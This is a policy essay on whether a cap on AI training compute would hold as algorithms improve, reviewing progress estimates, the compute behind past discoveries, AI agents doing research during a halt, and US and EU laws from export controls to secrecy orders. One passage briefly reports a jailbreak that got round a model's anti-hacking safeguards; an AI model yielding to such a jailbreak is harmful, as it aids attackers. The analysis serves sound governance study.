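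The dispute shows that scientists can stop dangerous work without suppressing what they have already learnt. It also shows that a partial publication ban needs a way to give the withheld details to people with a good reason to see them. An AI company would have the same problem if it withheld a method but wanted outside safety researchers to examine it. The two measures addressed different fears. Withholding the methods might have hindered a terrorist but would not have prevented an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin. The pause reduced the chance of an accident but left the methods available to anyone.

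The influenza case is weaker evidence about how well either measure would work for AI. Like the biologists who met at Asilomar, the influenza researchers depended heavily on public funds and could agree on a pause among themselves. A skilled laboratory also needs far less equipment to repeat a virus experiment than a company needs to train a frontier model. Publishing a method may therefore spread the danger more directly in biology than in AI, at least while frontier training requires thousands of chips.

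Biology also has no equivalent of a compute threshold, so the dispute gives no evidence about whether a numerical limit can last while researchers are still free to publish better methods.

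## Whether better algorithms undo a limit on training compute

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training because better methods would let companies train ever stronger models under a fixed cap on training compute. But researchers test their methods by training models. If the important discoveries come only from large experiments, a cap that forbids those experiments will slow research too, and governments may not need a separate ban on research.

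How long a cap on training compute stays effective depends on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and on how much of that progress would continue once large runs stopped. Researchers' estimates of the past rate range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and they know much less about what the rate would be under a cap.

### How fast the required compute falls

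*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The paper fits a formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that showed how well language models predicted the next word in standard collections of text. In the formula, a model's errors depend on its size, its training data and the year, which stands in for better methods. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to 3-fold. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, better prompting and longer reasoning.

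Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure closer to what people use models for. They combined 179 models' scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b rises as methods improve. The average estimate of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

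That figure depends heavily on k, which they could measure only in three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone implies a 4-fold rate and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold rate. Their full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much a halt would slow progress if research continued as before. With training compute fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with the 0.55 that leading models were gaining. An advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.05 units) would take about three and a half years instead of just under two. On these central figures, freezing the size of the largest training runs would slow progress by a little less than half.

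The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. Scher measured "catch-up", which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls once one model has reached it. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with record-low compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold in a weighted average. After considering other studies, he estimated a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

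Scher acknowledges that a few unusual models can distort these lines, and one line implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. He also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute may be offset by extra compute at inference. A commenter on the post thought the method was unreliable but agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviews all three estimates. Its author also worked on the 2024 study. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day. He acknowledges that his earlier study wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which might have made its growth rate as much as nine times too fast. The *International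 AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study.

For a training halt, the right rate depends on whether the concern is models that match today's best or models that surpass them. Catch-up includes distillation, which can bring a small model close to the level of the larger one it copies, but not beyond it. If nobody may train a stronger model to copy, companies could approach today's best models at something like Scher's rate, but to surpass them they would have to rely on methods that get more from the compute itself. The slower estimates are probably a better guide to that second stage. Matching a model that people may already run legally also adds less danger than surpassing it, although it matters if the original's owner had kept the weights secret or added safeguards.

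### What a fixed cap buys after three years

Suppose governments cap training at 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's draft, and the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. After three years it will have fallen by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold. A company could then use a legal run to train a model that takes 27 times as much compute today:

10^24 × 27 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

To hold capability constant instead, governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor:

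10^24 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, they will be 1,000 times more efficient after three years. Training at the original cap of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today, the limit Aguirre proposed. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's draft first requires anyone to report a run.

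| Fall in required compute per year | Estimate | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run after three years | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

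The last row is not a credible forecast. A cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would need almost 70 years to perform 2.2 × 10^29 operations, so there is no model trained with that much compute for anyone to match.

All these figures assume that the rate of progress stays constant for three years, is the same for small and large runs, and is unaffected by the halt. The past rate comes from a period when investment was growing rapidly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Past studies of AI software suggest the same. If a halt made investors less willing to fund research, progress would probably slow even without a research ban.

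Better algorithms also take longer to undo a low cap than a high one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the training compute of that year's frontier models at 10 to 100 times 10^24 FLOP. If the best existing model took 100 times the cap, legal runs would need a little over four years to match it if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold each year, or two years if it improved 10-fold. A cap set at the level of the largest existing run would start to permit stronger models than existing ones almost at once.

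Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run at the cap, although the cap still allows the same number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar improve about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a 3-fold annual gain from better methods, that would cut the cost of a given capability almost 4-fold a year, so inspectors would need to monitor smaller and smaller buyers.

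### How much compute discoveries have needed

Barnett looked for evidence on whether a cap would slow the research itself. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all its reported experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware.

Many algorithmic discoveries took little compute. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for every model in the paper, all trained on a single machine with eight chips. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could use 250 times that much without telling anyone.

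Barnett then asked which discoveries a cap would have prevented. If a rule had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to hardware equivalent to eight H100 chips, about half of the 36 discoveries would still have been possible. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at MIRI, and the conclusion supports its case for restricting research, but the rule he tested was stricter than a training halt. His FLOP cap applied to everything a researcher did in a given period, whereas a halt applies to each run separately. A laboratory could therefore comply with a halt while running many small experiments that together use far more compute than his cap allowed.

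Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Several of these were more efficient ways of performing the same mathematics, so researchers could check that the results were as good without training a whole model. Researchers sometimes needed many chips at once, however. The developers of ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. No limit on FLOP would have stopped this kind of work, but a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, like the one in MIRI's draft, would have forced ZeRO's developers to work in a monitored facility.

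However, discoveries that need little compute may be becoming rarer. Excluding those nine, the number of operations researchers used for each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The same rate implies a median of roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 2025, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped little of this research then but might begin to slow it within a few years.

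Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, because researchers seldom publish them. They also exclude later tests at larger scale, methods that closed laboratories keep secret, and everything in post-training. The first three omissions could make research appear to need less compute than it does, though post-training innovations may need less. On the other hand, researchers could probably have managed with less compute than they used. Those with plenty of chips have little reason to save them, and a cap would encourage people to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

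He also counted every innovation equally. Half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the progress or hardly any of it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 3-fold rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations mattered. They swapped components of a small modern transformer for older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a 2-fold difference. At small scale, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in total, even with generous estimates for innovations they had not tested.

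A likely explanation is that the benefit of a better algorithm can grow with the amount of compute used. Experiments at different amounts of compute compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend to the typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a ratio of 352.

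A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data also saves more in larger runs, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels. Innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale contribute only 2.6-fold. Multiplying these two gains by the transformer's gives roughly their total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new rule account for 88 per cent of the total.

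On this account, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from just two, which yielded more as companies trained larger models. A cap on training compute would stop those gains. If only the remaining 12 per cent of the logarithmic gain continued, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.1^0.12, or about 1.09, each year. After three years, a model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP today, instead of 2.7 × 10^25. A fixed cap could then remain effective for decades, and the case for restricting research would be much weaker.

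That reading is the most favourable to a halt without research limits, and it would be wrong if somebody found another idea as good as the transformer. The transformer's history partly supports both sides. It was discovered using only eight chips, so a compute cap in 2017 would not have stopped the paper, but a cap low enough to block the later large runs would have prevented most of the benefit.

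Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute to make discoveries harder to recognise, since an innovation that transforms large models may look unremarkable in small ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing the opposite problem, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". However, a laboratory under a cap would mainly want methods that work below it, and could test those at full size. It would miss methods that help only in larger models, but nobody could benefit from those until the halt ended.

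This study is not strong enough to rely on alone. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude. They did not test post-training, better data, or innovations made after 2023. Epoch AI also observes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains came mainly from scale.

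Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely cause of the progress. Companies now filter their training text carefully, generate some of it with other models and pay people to produce examples of the tasks they want a model to learn. In one early case, developers used distillation to keep 97 per cent of a model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the original training compute. Work on data may need no large experiments and little algorithmic research. If better data drives most of the progress, a training halt would slow that progress less than Gundlach and colleagues suggest, and a research restriction aimed at algorithms might not cover work on data.

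### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

If governments limited compute for experiments, companies could hire more researchers to choose the experiments carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well that would work. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratios of research compute to staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

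Their measure is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company increases its compute per employee by about 2 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour can largely replace each other. If it is near zero, a company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

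Whitfill and Wu found that whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how research compute is measured. When they counted total compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which implies that researchers could make up for the shortage. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result implies that a shortage of large experiments stops progress however many researchers a company employs.

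They do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many were estimates. They also assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's later estimate that the runs behind released models took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024.

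Even the second version gives only limited support to a training halt. In that version, research slows when models grow faster than the compute available for experiments, because each near-frontier experiment uses a larger share of it. A cap would stop the largest legal models from growing, and a company could use the chips it no longer needed for large runs to run many more experiments at the size of the cap. To slow research this way, governments would have to limit each company's total compute for experiments, which a cap on single runs does not do.

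A training halt would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress without banning it, by removing gains that depend on scale and delaying the discovery of methods for larger models. The evidence does not support the claim that progress would stop. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed cap might stay effective for a long time, while Barnett's suggest that people could keep finding methods that weaken it. Governments that chose a halt without restricting research would have to keep measuring algorithmic progress and be ready to lower the cap.

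### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can also do this research during a training halt. The halt limits what researchers can test, but it permits inference, which an agent uses to read papers, propose a method and write the code. The agent can then test its idea in a small training run below the cap, as the Claude agents in Chen and colleagues' alignment study did.

In his later paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. After a halt, companies could also run research agents on the chips they had been using for large training runs.

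The essay *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* adds that an AI system can become more useful without any training, much as a person becomes more capable with new tools and instruction manuals. It argues that limiting which requests people may send to a model would probably not work, because people could break a forbidden request into several permitted ones. It favors dismantling the AI chip supply chain, which goes far beyond a training halt.

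There are early signs of such research. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic produced the figure itself and used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is weaker evidence than an outside measurement would be.

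The figure also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose the 26 per cent corresponds to researchers' time, Claude does its share instantly, and the researchers move to the remaining 74 per cent. The work would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), which is a considerable gain but far from runaway progress.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask when progress would begin to speed up by itself. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it happens without growth in human labour or training compute. A halt comes close to meeting this condition because it prevents training compute from growing.

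Researchers calculate that, for AI progress to accelerate itself, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From AI engineers' reports of how much AI tools help them, they estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. This is too small for a self-sustaining acceleration at present, though they describe the calculation as rough and say the effect has been growing. Shortages of chips for experiments, good data or human judgement could also weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

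A low cap would interrupt this loop for a while. Better algorithms produce a better AI researcher only when somebody uses them to train one. If the strongest existing model took 100 times as much compute as the cap allows, new legal models would take about four years to match it at the 3-fold rate. Until then, companies would use much the same AI researchers, improved by better tools and perhaps some fine-tuning. With a cap at today's frontier, companies could use each better method to train a stronger AI researcher almost immediately.

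Algorithmic progress can also continue below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. An agent that never improves can still find methods that make a fixed compute cap less effective, and a company can run thousands of copies of that agent, which it can't do with a human researcher. To stop this research, governments would have to restrict inference. OpenAI's September pause on inference with tools would have stopped much of it, but the pause also stopped useful work.

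Barnett's plan would restrict inference on "catastrophically dangerous" models, among which he includes models that can substantially help to develop dangerous ones. If Claude already does enough of Anthropic's research to qualify, governments would have to monitor inference from the first day of a halt. They would then need to distinguish a company's AI research from the ordinary programming its customers do with the same model.

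## Which laws reach computing, models, research and publication

A government would need legal power to cap training compute, lower the cap as methods improved or monitor inference. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that forbids a training run for being too large. Both have laws on what a run needs or produces, such as chips, models, technical information, skilled people and money. Lawmakers mostly wrote these laws to keep technology from rivals or to make developers disclose risks, so the laws cover some stages between an idea and a released model but not others.

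### Compute thresholds in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the thresholds for frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The law then treats the model as a systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. Developers may contest the classification (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

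The Commission can change the figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling would need a similar power, but lowering the EU threshold would only extend the same duties to more developers. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market, but this power does not extend to stopping a training run.

Two exclusions in the EU AI Act protect research. Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. Recital 25, an explanatory passage available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusions on the grounds that the Act should respect freedom of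 science. A laboratory could therefore train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP, study it and delete it without having any obligations to the Commission.

A company that plans to sell its model, by contrast, may have duties under the EU AI Act before release, because the duties for systemic-risk models cover a model's whole life, including development (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the Act's relevance during development and the limits of the research exemption among the points companies find unclear.

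It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own use. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues in an unreviewed draft that it does, unless the company built the model and uses it only for scientific research and development. On his reading, the Act would cover a model that drafts the company's contracts as well as its training code. A model used only for AI research might be excluded, so an exclusion meant for academic freedom could also protect the automated research that Barnett fears would continue during a halt.

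Among European rules, the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a halt. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, a judgement each company makes about its own model.

California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's unofficial copy, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. It must publish a report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

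Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California does not require permission to train a model, and these duties do not let the state stop a training run.

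New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, combined with a computing cost of more than $100 million, and exempted universities doing academic research. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not to train one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on terms that brought it closer to California's law.

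President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report training runs above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these thresholds directly supports a halt, but they would make a law imposing one easier to write. California's law defines the relevant developers, a group Brookings thought would be hard even to list, and closes a loophole by counting post-training towards its threshold. These laws would help even less with a publication ban. California requires developers to publish safety information, although they may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety or national security.

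### Chips and rented computing

Export law comes closer to stopping a training run because it can deny a developer the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use (civil and military) technology. Since October 2022, BIS has repeatedly tightened its controls on advanced chips to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

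Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the hardware limits. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to whoever holds the chips after export, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing them.

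BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, the limit comes to

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips

At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 31 days but would take more than eight years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore seriously hinders frontier training by the companies it covers, even though it does not limit the size of any run.

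Exporters also have to ask what the computing is for. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule extends to a data centre whose customer is outside China but trains models for a Chinese company. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content. The rule is the closest US law comes to a control on training, and a government could use the same customer checks to enforce a halt abroad. But it depends on who the customer is, so an American company that trains in Texas on chips it bought in the United States needs no export licence.

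It is also uncertain whether the rule as a whole is lawful. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. BIS issued the rule even though Congress has not passed the bill.

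### Technical information and foreign researchers

The EAR cover source code and unpublished technical data as well as goods (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California makes what the rules call a "deemed export" to that colleague's country, although nothing has left the United States. Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the technology, the colleague's nationality and employer, and the intended use.

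The EAR do not apply to published information, meaning information that anyone may obtain and share without restriction. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign journal if she intends it to become public. The Dutch government was stricter and required an export licence for Fouchier's influenza paper.

The fundamental research exclusion protects work before it is published. According to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), it covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If they qualify, they can work with colleagues from any country, including China.

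The policy behind this exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985 and which is still in force. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities, the government should classify it. Otherwise the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, except as US statutes provide. The directive is a weak obstacle to a publication ban, because a later president could replace it and Congress could override it by statute.

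These rules help a company keep its research secret, but they do little to stop anyone from publishing research. The EAR can restrict whom OpenAI tells about a better training method it has kept private, but they would not apply if a university discovered the same method and posted it online. Aschenbrenner's proposal to protect "algorithmic secrets" fits this system fairly well, while MIRI's proposal to stop people from publishing such methods would reverse the system's treatment of published research.

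Mayer Brown sees signs that the government may be narrowing the protection for open research. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told agencies to guard against misappropriation of research. The National Science Foundation now places restrictions on awards to people and institutions associated with certain foreign talent programmes, and requires training in research security. Bills introduced in September 2025 would bar federal money for fundamental research done with certain Chinese institutions. Another proposal would have made universities track some researchers after they left, but Congress dropped it.

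These measures concern who may take part and who pays. They have not changed the exclusion in the regulations, and none forbids researchers to publish training methods. I would therefore say they have so far narrowed collaboration rather than publication.

Controls on information could still restrict research indirectly. When the first Trump administration considered export controls on AI and other emerging technologies in 2018, Stanford's director of export compliance told Axios that leading universities refuse export-controlled work as a matter of policy. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* reports that these universities want students of any citizenship to be able to take part. If BIS listed AI training methods as controlled technology and removed the exclusion, these universities might stop researching them without being ordered to.

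### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a rule that controlled model weights for the first time. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would likely have refused licences outside a group of trusted countries. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on certain hardware subject to US export rules. BIS did not think any existing model met the threshold.

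The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most heavily trained published one, so a developer anywhere could have narrowed the control by publishing a larger model. Even at full strength, the rule would not have supported a training halt or a publication ban. A company could have trained any model in the United States and published the weights, but it would have needed permission to send them privately to a customer in India.

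In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed the control on model weights and most of the other provisions. No general US export control now applies specifically to model weights.

### Export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply.

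Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards against hacking. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Hoefer notes that the letter was not public, so outsiders had to rely on second-hand accounts of its scope and reasons.

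The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that had fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, attacked the measure. EFF called it an executive order, but the only recent executive order on the subject, from 2 June, had set up voluntary cooperation between companies and the government. EFF argued that Mythos was not dangerous enough to justify special treatment, that comparable models faced no such controls, and that the shutdown took a useful tool from people who find and fix security flaws. It also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On free speech, it argued that software, including a language model, is a means of expressing ideas.

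Other critics questioned whether Commerce had the power to do this. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies the two grounds that Commerce claimed. One was a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

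The lawyers found the second ground plausible on the facts, given what the models could reportedly do, but they knew of no precedent for using it against every foreigner. Commerce had also never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. And it had to treat answering a foreign user's question over the internet as an export, which contradicted three advisory opinions still on the BIS website. Reddie (2026) similarly notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a model's weights can stay in the United States while people everywhere use its abilities.

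A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This did not settle whether the controls had been legal.

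The episode shows that the government can get a finished model switched off within hours if the company complies. The letter was almost the opposite of a training halt, because it did not stop Anthropic from training a successor or publishing research. A similar letter covering a model still in development might slow training, because foreign engineers could not work on the model without a licence. But American engineers could carry on, and a court might well ask what had been exported.

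### Secrecy orders and research grants

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is one of the few American laws that can forbid private inventors to disclose their own work. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies may inspect the application. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Anyone who knowingly violates an order can go to prison for up to two years. Applicants who obey can claim compensation for damage the order causes.

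A secrecy order could suppress a new training method if the inventor applied for a patent before publishing. It could not apply to a researcher who posts the method online without seeking a patent, which is common in machine learning. It also does not forbid the inventor's company from using the method in secret. The act would therefore work poorly as a ban on publication and would not halt training.

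The government can also classify information, but generally only information that it owns or controls or that was produced for it. The main exception is secret nuclear data under the Atomic Energy Act.

Public funding gives the government more influence, at least over people who need the money. An agency can decline to fund a kind of research, as the United States did with certain virus experiments from 2014 to 2017, or attach conditions to a grant, such as requiring researchers to submit papers for review. Researchers who accept a national security restriction of that kind may lose the fundamental research exclusion, and export controls could then apply to their discussions with foreign students.

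Mayer Brown warns that universities that break their funding conditions may face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. But grant conditions bind only recipients, and frontier companies pay for their own training. Funding rules could stop a publicly funded training run or keep a university group from publishing without affecting the companies that a halt is mainly meant to stop.

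### From a university paper to a large run

Suppose a group at an American university, with a federal grant and students from several countries, discovers how to train language models with a quarter of the usual compute. Its small experiments fall far below every threshold. The foreign students can take part because the group intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions. Under Directive 189, the government would have to classify the work or find a statute that let it intervene. The university might first apply for a patent, which would let defence agencies seek a secrecy order, but they would have to act before the group posted its paper. Once the paper is public, export law does not apply to it.

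An American company then reads the paper. It had planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have made its model a frontier model under California law. With the new method, it needs only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same capability. That is below California's threshold, so California's duties don't apply to the model. It is still above the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe.

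The company might prefer to spend its whole budget and train a better model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would then have to give California a report when it released the model and, if its revenue were high enough, a safety framework. No authority would have to approve the run in either case.

A Chinese company that read the same paper and rented chips in Malaysia up to the limit in the November rule would need almost 17 years for the larger run, and still more than four for the smaller one. Better algorithms therefore weaken export controls as well as compute caps.

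A training halt in the United States would therefore need an act of Congress. The act would have to ban training runs above a threshold, or require a licence for them, regardless of who the developer is or where in the country the chips are. It would also have to give an agency the power to inspect data centres, demand records and impose penalties heavy enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress would have to decide whether the agency could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and whether safety research could get exemptions. Congress could borrow definitions from California law and customer checks from BIS.

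The EU would also need new legislation, because Article 2(8) excludes most development before release from the AI Act and the Commission cannot turn a duty to report into a prohibition. An international treaty would require similar laws in every country that trains large models.

A publication ban would need separate legal changes. Congress could make it an offence to disclose certain training methods, or BIS could try to remove the exclusions for published information and fundamental research. Either measure would face a First Amendment challenge. A halt on training could leave these protections for research in place, and only MIRI's proposal, which combines a halt with restrictions on research, would have to override them.

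| Instrument | What it acts on | Could it support a training halt? | Could it support a publication ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on chips and rented computing | Chips and computing | Partly, by denying computing to certain foreign companies | No |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Training runs and models meant for the market | No, it creates duties and records | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | Training runs and their developers | No, they create duties and records | No, California requires some publication |
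| January 2025 control on weights, removed in November 2026 | Closed weights | No | No, published weights were exempt |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic, since withdrawn | Use of finished models by foreigners | Only indirectly, if it kept foreign staff from working on a new model | No |
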